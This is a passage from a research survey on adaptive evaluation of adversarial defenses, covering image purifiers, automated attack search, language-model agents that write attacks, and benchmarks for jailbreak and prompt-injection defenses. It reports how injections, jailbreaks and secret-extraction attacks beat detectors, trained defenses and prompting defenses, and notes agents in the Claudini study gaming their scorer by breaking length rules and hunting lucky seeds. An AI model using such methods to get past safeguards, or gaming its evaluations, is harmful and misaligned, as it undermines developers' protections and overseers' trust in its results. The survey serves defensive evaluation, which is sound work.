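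Papers rarely report discarded variants, so this kind of selection is hard to document. But Nie and colleagues compared three ways of removing noise in DiffPure. Under AutoAttack, two of them had robust accuracies of 38.54% and 39.86%, while the third, which they proposed, had 70.64%. The variant with 39.86% was deterministic, and they suggested that its lack of randomness made it more vulnerable. Attacks using exact gradients later reduced the proposed randomized method's accuracy to about 42%, so most of its 30-point lead was probably measurement error. Nie and colleagues may not have chosen it for its score, but anyone choosing by AutoAttack would have picked it.

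*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* set DiffPure's noise level *t\** to 0.1 for the main ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 for the ℓ2 test, but a real defender has to choose one setting before knowing the attack. In a separate comparison, the paper used a single value for three kinds of attack.

### Real gains from randomness and test-time computation

Under the strongest of these attacks, DiffPure still classifies about 42% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, although its classifier has no adversarial training. Attacks usually reduce such a classifier to 0% accuracy. The best adversarially trained networks do much better at this budget, but DiffPure can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

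DiffPure's ℓ2 result has held up better. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% at a budget of 0.5, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with exact gradients and 50 purifications per image. With one purification per image, they measured 70.00%.

Part of the benefit appears to come from what the diffusion model has learned about images, not just from its randomness. Du and colleagues tested a related purifier that had 35.48% robust accuracy at 8/255 when trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7.65% when trained on pictures of food. If random noise alone had been stopping the attack, the training images should have mattered much less.

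Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defenses promising, despite the results for the nine they tested. They suggest that extra computation could become an advantage if it increases the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. That would require a threat model that limits the attacker's computation, and the defense would still have to be fast enough to use. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks.

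RobustBench's rules exclude randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, even though it can provide a probabilistic guarantee of robustness. A defense's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence that it failed.

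## Automating the search for adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks corrected many of the results in the previous section, but experts designed nearly all of these attacks by hand. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they broke. But they also found that the necessary tools already existed, so a program might be able to break each defense by trying combinations of known tools until one worked.

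### Searching combinations of known attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program and called it Adaptive AutoAttack, or A³. (The 2022 method with almost the same name, which gives attacks better starting directions, is a different one.) They studied published adaptive attacks and collected the parts that experts kept reusing. Every attack that A³ can build combines:

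- one of eight attack algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps and whether to average gradients over random draws;
- an optional change to the model that makes it easier to attack, either by removing a layer or by replacing it with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA);
- a loss function, such as cross-entropy, the Difference of Logits Ratio, or the distance to the logits of an ordinary image from another class.

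Let *t(f)* be the altered version of the defended model *f*, and let *s* be the attack that runs on it. A³ looks for the pair that fools the real defense on the most images:

$$\max_{s,\,t}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(s(x_i,\,t(f))\big)\neq y_i\right]$$

The altered model only helps to generate adversarial examples. An attack that fools *t(f)* but not *f* scores nothing.

The number of possible combinations is enormous, so the program searches in stages:

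1. Run Auto-PGD with every available stand-in and every removable layer removed in turn, and keep the altered model that works best.
2. Try 64 attacks on 100 images, using the results so far to choose promising settings for the next attempt.
3. Keep the best quarter of the attacks, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, then repeat the search on the rest. The standard version finds three attacks in this way.

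Running 64 attacks on 10,000 images would take 640,000 attempts. Searching for one attack in stages takes 6,400 attempts on the first 100 images, then 3,200 and 1,600 as fewer attacks remain, for a total of 11,200.

A³ can also train its own stand-ins. Athalye and colleagues had worked out a stand-in for thermometer encoding by hand. A³ trained a small network to approximate the encoding, and a 50-step attack using this network reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 18.5% when the stand-in returned its input unchanged.

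Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On ten of the models, A³ reduced robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more. On the other 14, its results ranged from 0.68 points lower to 0.37 points higher. For three of the defenses, there were also attacks designed by hand:

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by hand |
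|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on noise and class boundaries | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

On the first defense, A³ used eight attacks instead of three and beat the adaptive attack by the defense's own designers. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues removed the finite-difference method that experts had used, to test whether A³ could find another effective attack. It found one that was almost as good. Against the last detector, A³ chose a fairly weak version of PGD. This weakness helped because the detector was designed to detect unusually confident mistakes, which this attack did not produce.

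These results contradict the strict form of the 2020 claim, since A³ adapted its attacks to each defense without an expert. However, Yao and colleagues built its search space from existing attacks, so it could not have used an entirely new idea. They expected that new types of attack would still come from experts.

A³ gained least over AutoAttack on five of the best models then on RobustBench, all adversarially trained. It lowered their measured accuracy by at most 0.08 points, and every attack it found was a variant of Auto-PGD. Either AutoAttack's figures for these models were already close to the truth, or the search space lacked an attack that would break them. The attacks A³ found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but finding them took about as long as running AutoAttack once.

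### Language models that write the attack

A³ can only combine parts that someone has already programmed, but a language model can write new code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could do all the programming for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defense accepted at a leading security conference. AI-Guardian stamps a secret pattern over part of each image. Its network learns to label stamped images according to a secretly shuffled list of classes, and the system then reverses the shuffle.

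Carlini planned an attack that recovers these secrets one at a time. For example, it finds the pixels the stamp covers by changing each pixel in turn and checking which changes don't affect the output. The finished attack reduced robust accuracy from a reported 98% to 8%.

GPT-4 wrote all the code, but the ideas were Carlini's, including several that failed. Carlini had no doubt that writing the code by hand would have been faster. GPT-4 often did what Carlini wanted even when an instruction was imprecise, but when it misunderstood one, it wrote the wrong code instead of asking for clarification. Breaking the defense also required no new technique, and the original evaluation had already failed the usual checks. The attacks in that evaluation succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, twice the full range of a pixel.

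### AutoAdvExBench

By 2025, language models could work as agents, running programs, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent could break a published defense without help.

To collect defenses, the researchers started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o reduced those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then hand-picked 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. They included only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack that works on one version will probably work on the others.

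Most of the code did not run even after hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers got the defenses from 46 papers working, which gave 51 implementations because some papers propose several defenses or have multiple versions of the code. They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyse.

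The agent can receive the defense's paper and source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered version of each image within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It may use any method, with no limit on time or failed attempts. In early tests, giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made results worse.

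The main result is a curve of each defense's robust accuracy, sorted from lowest to highest. To summarize the results in one number, the researchers count the defenses that are broken, meaning their robust accuracy falls below half their clean accuracy. An attacker who returns the images unchanged leaves average accuracy at 85.8%.

Even a perfect attacker might not break every defense by this rule. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half the clean figure. The highest possible score on the benchmark is therefore unknown.

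General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defenses, so the researchers built an agent that works through four steps. It rewrites the defense as a function from image to class probabilities, makes that function differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to PGD. The table shows the number of real implementations, out of 51, for which each model completed each step.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
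|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses, and half of those failures came at the first step, before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

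The agents also had trouble adapting attacks. In one case, the agent wrote its own gradient for an operation that had none, but this gradient returned the sum of the input pixels, which gives no useful direction. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that survived the earlier steps, the agent never found a way around them. The agents were therefore better at getting a standard attack to run on unfamiliar code than at working out why it had failed.

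The benchmark's scores rose between the March 2025 preprint and the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

| Version | Attacker | Real defenses broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Preprint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
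| ICML | Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. An agent's performance on exercises with clean code is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on research code. Some of the defenses had published breaks that a model could have seen in training, but this probably did not inflate the preprint's scores much, since giving the model the attack paper made little difference.

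Both sets of figures are now old. The project's public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has no results for 2026 models. Newer agents would probably score higher, given that Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities in conventional software into working exploits in *ExploitGym* (2026) when standard protections were off.

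### Agents that design attack algorithms

AutoAdvExBench requires a working attack on one defense. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to improve the attack algorithms themselves. These white-box attacks use a language model's gradients to search for a short string that, when added to the input, makes the model produce a chosen output.

Panfilov and colleagues gave each agent a library of more than 30 published attacks and a program that scored any new attack under a fixed limit on computation. The agent repeatedly wrote a variant, ran it and read the score, in one case going through 124 versions. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the published attacks with Optuna, a standard optimization program.

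One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks text against a safety policy. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new attack succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

The other was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The agents developed their attacks only on smaller, unrelated models, where the goal was to make the model output random text. The researchers then tested these attacks on Meta-SecAlign, using 50 ordinary tasks. The table shows how well each agent's attacks did on one of the smaller models (a lower loss is better) and on Meta-SecAlign.

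| Designer of the attack | Loss on random test targets | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | Not given |
| Best published attack, tuned with Optuna | 2.45 | 82% |
| Best published attack, untuned | 4.02 | Not given |

Tuning alone produces much of the improvement over the untuned attack, and GLM-5.1 did worse than tuning. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported 100% success, compared with 56% for the best existing method, a lead of 44 points. The revised version of November 2026 reports a lead of 18 points. An agent's advantage therefore depends heavily on how much effort goes into the older attacks.

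Most of the new algorithms combined features of published ones, as A³ does, although the agents could also rewrite those features. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The most original additions were ways to restart a stuck search. They regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because their set-up required the agent to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person would test smaller pieces.

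Some agents also raised their scores without improving the attack. In one run, later versions of Claude's attack used a longer string than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds, which lowered the loss during development but did not help on new targets. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search from a string containing the target text. The rules allowed this, but it was not a better algorithm, so the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

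Panfilov and colleagues argue that attacks developed by agents should be the minimum test for any new defense, and that a defense that fails this test has no credible claim to robustness. This follows if the threat model allows white-box access, because a successful attack breaks the defense regardless of who or what designed it. Their experiment on Meta-SecAlign is weaker evidence that agents can automate *adaptive* attacks, since the winning algorithms came from work on other models. It shows that existing general-purpose attacks could have been stronger.

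### When adaptation is cheap

The agents in the AutoAdvExBench preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. A³'s searches took at most 17 hours on one graphics processor under its usual time limits. With costs and run times this low, designers can run an adaptive attack before they publish, and reviewers can repeat it if the code is available. Experts can then concentrate on the defenses that survive. Automated attackers are also used to test language-model defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026) succeeded against four of five defenses that had withstood a fixed set of attacks.

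When the agent reports a successful attack, a separate program can check the altered images, so nobody has to trust the agent. Zhang and colleagues recommended this check after their own mistake with Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

A failed search is harder to interpret, as A³'s results on another k-Winners-Take-All model show. At a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack measured 64.91% robust accuracy and A³ measured 63.56%. Both figures overstated the model's robustness, though their agreement could have been taken as confirmation. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image, at least ten times the usual limit, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The successful attack took 38 hours to run, after a 26-hour search.

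How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how often the search succeeds on defenses that can be broken. Suppose that a new defense is breakable with probability *p*, and that the search breaks a share *s* of breakable defenses and never breaks a sound one. After a failed search, the probability that the defense is breakable is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose a defense can be broken with probability *p*, and an agent breaks a breakable defense with probability *s*. If *p* is 90% and *s* is 40%, which is close to the best score on AutoAdvExBench, a failed search lowers the probability that the defense can be broken only to 84%. If *s* is 90%, it falls to 47%. The success rate also varies with the type of defense. An agent that cannot run TensorFlow 1 code has *s* = 0 for every defense written in it, so its failure on those defenses is no evidence that they are robust. Evaluators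 should therefore report how far the agent got, and they could run its final attack on a planted adversarial example, as Zimmermann and colleagues do for attacks written by people.

Lessons from attacking image defenses may also not apply in other domains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms break image defenses more reliably than people do, whereas people still devise most new attacks on computer systems.

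Searches that are easy to repeat also have the selection problem described for AutoAttack, because a designer can keep revising a defense until a particular agent no longer breaks it. A different agent or a person should therefore attack the final version.

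## Adaptive evaluation of defenses for language models

Attackers target language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer wants it to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, because an agent that can send emails or make payments may do so on the attacker's orders.

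Designers of defenses against both threats have mostly tested their work with a fixed list of prompts or an existing attack algorithm that they did not adapt to the defense. Many reported attack success rates near zero, and other researchers then broke their defenses, as had happened with images. But the standards developed for image defenses are hard to apply to text.

### What text lacks

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Tests of image defenses rely on a small, measurable limit on changes to the image, a clear definition of an error and an efficient gradient-based attack.

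The perturbation budget for images is meant to keep the correct label unchanged. A jailbreak does not have to stay close to any original text, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. The attacker can invent a fictional setting, spread a request over many messages or write pages of text. Under some threat models, the attacker can even fine-tune the model.

Harmfulness is harder to judge than a wrong label because it has no formal definition. Someone without expertise may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A literal definition would also count a response as harmful when it only repeats harmful text from the prompt, which gives the attacker nothing new. Prompt injection is easier to score because a tester can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. Testing this requires a simulated environment with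 working tools. Testers usually use AgentDojo, which gives an agent office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and plants attacks in the data it reads.

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot change it in small steps, such as the 1/255 steps possible with image pixels. The best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest which tokens to replace and then tries the replacements. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimize only 20 tokens. GCG also cannot calculate harmfulness directly, so it usually relies on the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random and note that the strongest attacks are still found by people.

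Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, so a jailbreak defense does not necessarily have an easier task than an image classifier, even though it only has to block certain outputs. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem scientifically start with narrower versions that have formal definitions, such as one that limits the attacker to a prefix of fixed length.

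### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Earlier papers on automated jailbreaks had used at least nine different test set-ups, according to Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*. Their benchmark provides 510 harmful requests, called behaviors, and one way of scoring the answers. An attack *g* writes *N* prompts *xᵢ* for a behavior *y*, and its success rate on a model *f* is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

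Here *f_T(xᵢ)* is the model's answer, up to *T* tokens long. The classifier *c* returns 1 if the answer carries out the behavior or is a clear attempt to do so, even if the result is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Under an older scoring method that searched for set phrases, changing *T* alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes *T* at 512.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found no attack that worked well on every model and no model that resisted every attack. They also trained a model on GCG attacks that they kept updating during training. GCG succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust existing models. The training helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG. Adversarial training on images has the same limitation.

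Like AutoAttack, HarmBench runs the same set of attacks on every model, but its attacks are much less reliable. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacks vary, because Chao and colleagues expect a good attack to differ from one defense to the next. It fixes the behaviors, the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the length of the answers and the judge that scores them. Anyone can submit an attack, and the project publishes the successful prompts. Five of RobustBench's creators worked on JailbreakBench, and its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code.

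JailbreakBench lists 100 harmful behaviors and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests reveal defenses that refuse too often, and the leaderboard flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of them.

Its first results for defenses were nevertheless static. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on undefended models and ran them again with each defense switched on. On the open model Vicuna, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text reduced GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%, because GCG produces gibberish. A popular hand-written jailbreak succeeded 90% of the time with or without the filter. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this is possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Similarly, an attack on an image classifier gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

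### When the judge is wrong

Both benchmarks need a program, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. To choose one, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak examples and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The table compares six judges with the experts' majority verdict.

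| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers judged harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

If a share *a* of attacks truly succeeds, a judge that misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *w* of harmless ones reports

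$$a(1-m)+(1-a)w$$

With the error rates in the table, a true success rate of 90% would be measured as about 36% using Llama Guard, and a true rate of 10% would be measured as about 67% using the search for set phrases. These figures are only illustrations, since the errors depend on the answers being judged. A good judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success, and a third of the test examples were harmless ones chosen to be confusing.

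Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the judges used in earlier papers handled three unusual kinds of answer badly: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request.

A defense's output filter can also resemble the judge used to evaluate it. The filter then blocks the answers that the judge would count as successful attacks and lets through the harmful ones that the judge misses, so the measured attack success rate is close to zero whether or not the defense is safe. JailbreakBench therefore bars submissions from using its judge.

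Automated attackers also exploit scoring errors. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker had to make a model output a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defense. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

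*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the closest language-model equivalent of the 2018 and 2020 studies that broke groups of image defenses. Its researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and argued that a defense is not secure if someone can break it with a few days of computation on GPUs.

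All of their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring them, selecting the best and using these to guide the next proposals. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** GCG proposes changes to individual tokens. The researchers consider it unreliable and used it on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, sees the result and revises it over five rounds. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked.
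- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search makes up to 800 queries per test case.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The figures for the two prompting defenses against injection, the four detectors and MELON are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Fixed attack" is AgentDojo's built-in template.

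| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks | Not given | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Not given | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Not given | 100% |
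| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Not given | Over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

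Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defense. The researchers warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense.

The results also depend on the underlying model. On three of the four models tested, the success rate against the two prompting defenses for injection rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to 95% or more with the search. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% without a defense. Spotlighting may have helped on that model, although the researchers conclude that the prompting defenses added no robustness. The fixed attack could not have shown any benefit there, because it never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even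 without a defense.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all train a model on examples of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares the failure of these defenses to that of image models trained on weak or precomputed adversarial examples. The agents in *Claudini* also broke Meta-SecAlign.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. Against an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it, so secrecy gave MELON little protection.

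The detectors also interfered with ordinary tasks. A Gemini agent completed 74% of them without a defense, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. A detector tuned to interfere less might stop fewer attacks.

### People against the search

The search and the human participants attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

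The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced this share from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON may therefore stop most casual attackers, but a determined attacker can still succeed. Participants varied widely in skill, so the average is a poor guide to what the best of them can do.

*The Attacker Moves Second* left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen test cases, the injected text could not affect the plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail. The study's results therefore do not apply to these defenses, which limit the kinds of task an agent can handle.

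### Cheaper adaptive tests

Few researchers can organize a contest or train an attacker with reinforcement learning. *AutoDojo* (2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed injections with ones that a language model rewrites for each defended agent. This model doesn't know which defense is in use and receives only the success rate of each injection. It has six attempts to improve on existing attacks, and each injection must work across several user requests.

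The study covered ten defenses and five models. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Defense | Type | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

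PIGuard's figure is much lower than the 71% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The models and tasks differed, but the attacker also had only six attempts, compared with 800 queries in that paper. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mostly on weak defenses, because its rules forbid reusing any attack it started with. A tester should therefore count a case as a success for the attacker if either attack works.

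*AutoDojo* also shows that the risk depends on how fully the user's request specifies the action. If the request tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, an injected instruction can look like an ordinary item on the list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the request left the action open and 17.3% of cases where it stated the action and all its details. A benchmark with mostly precise requests would make this detector look safer.

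Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, made a similar comparison for jailbreaks. They ran 300 HarmBench prompts once each, then let a small language model make up to ten attempts at each behavior. Their own layered defense marks the user's text as data, adds a safety reminder and has the model review its answer in a separate context. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B:

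| Defense | Fixed prompts | Ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% |

On Qwen, most of the increase came from the extra attempts, not from reading the model's replies. The fixed test ranked the four options correctly on Qwen but put two defenses in the wrong order on Llama 3.1 8B. The layered defense was best on both models under both tests, so it offers some protection, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

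Bayoumi and colleagues also planned to use JailbreakBench, but dropped it because the undefended models already refused nearly all its prompts, with an attack success rate of only 2.2%. A fixed set of prompts can therefore become useless for comparing defenses within two years, even though the same models remain easy to jailbreak in other ways.

### Agents that use web pages

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses for agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. It uses 360 mock pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up with an ordinary-looking notice and a button. The button leads to a download, login form or permission request controlled by the attacker, and the screenshot doesn't show where it leads.

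The attacker knows how the defense works but not its weights, and has ten rounds to revise the pop-up using the defense's responses. The threat model requires the pop-up to keep its theme and look harmless. This requirement partly serves the purpose of a perturbation budget, but the keyword check that enforces it is much less precise than a distance limit.

The benchmark uses page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs to record whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action, so it needs no language model as a judge. If the defense raises an alarm before the harmful action, the attack fails.

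Zhang and colleagues tested 10 defense configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt and guards that check each action against the user's request. On average, the attacker achieved the harmful action in 91.87% of cases against the screenshot-only agents and 91.99% against the others. A guard that sees only the screenshot lacks the information it needs to recognize a harmful link, so better training alone might not fix this weakness.

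### Defenses outside the model

Other defenses assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what the model can do afterward. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares this approach to the solution to SQL injection, in which attackers insert commands into a database query. Programmers solved it by setting the query's structure before adding the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognize malicious text. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

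The defense system Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the task allows. Another, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from and stops untrusted data from influencing actions it should not affect. In their designers' tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections within its threat model.

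These systems also did well in *AutoDojo*. Its attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and a related system called ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time, even when the request didn't specify the action. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks more than any other defense. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

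Most published results for these systems come from fixed attacks, as most results for detectors once did. Narisetty and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive protocol. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, knows the defense and can optimize against it, but can't alter the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. This attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, which may be much harder than evading a detector.

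They first applied the protocol to Progent on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, the fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack written by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed attack, which is a warning sign because an attacker who knows the defense could have used the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they used one template on a weak model and that an optimized attack might do better. Still, their result and that of *AutoDojo*, which used a different attacker and stronger models, give some reason to think Progent is harder to break than a detector.

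Enforcing rules in code also leaves some gaps. The system has to separate trusted text from untrusted text, but a user can paste in an attacker's text by mistake. Progent uses a language model to write its rules, so an attacker might try to influence that step. Many of these systems are better at blocking harmful actions than at stopping data from leaking through permitted ones.

### Filtering the output

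A filter on the model's answers is a simpler form of protection outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a model's system prompt. An automated attacker tried to extract them through conversation, making ten attempts per round and revising the most successful ones. Each leaked secret added 0.30 to an answer's score, and smaller leaks added 0.05 or 0.10. A defense counted as broken when a single answer scored at least 0.9.

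They tested nine configurations, including one with no defense, which broke within 25 rounds. The table shows seven of the others:

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of system instructions over the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the system prompt | 277 |
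| Output filter | Not broken in 500 rounds |
| All of the above combined | Not broken in 500 rounds |

The output filter blocks any answer that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the last two configurations three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run, and found no leaks. They conclude that application code, not the model, must enforce security.

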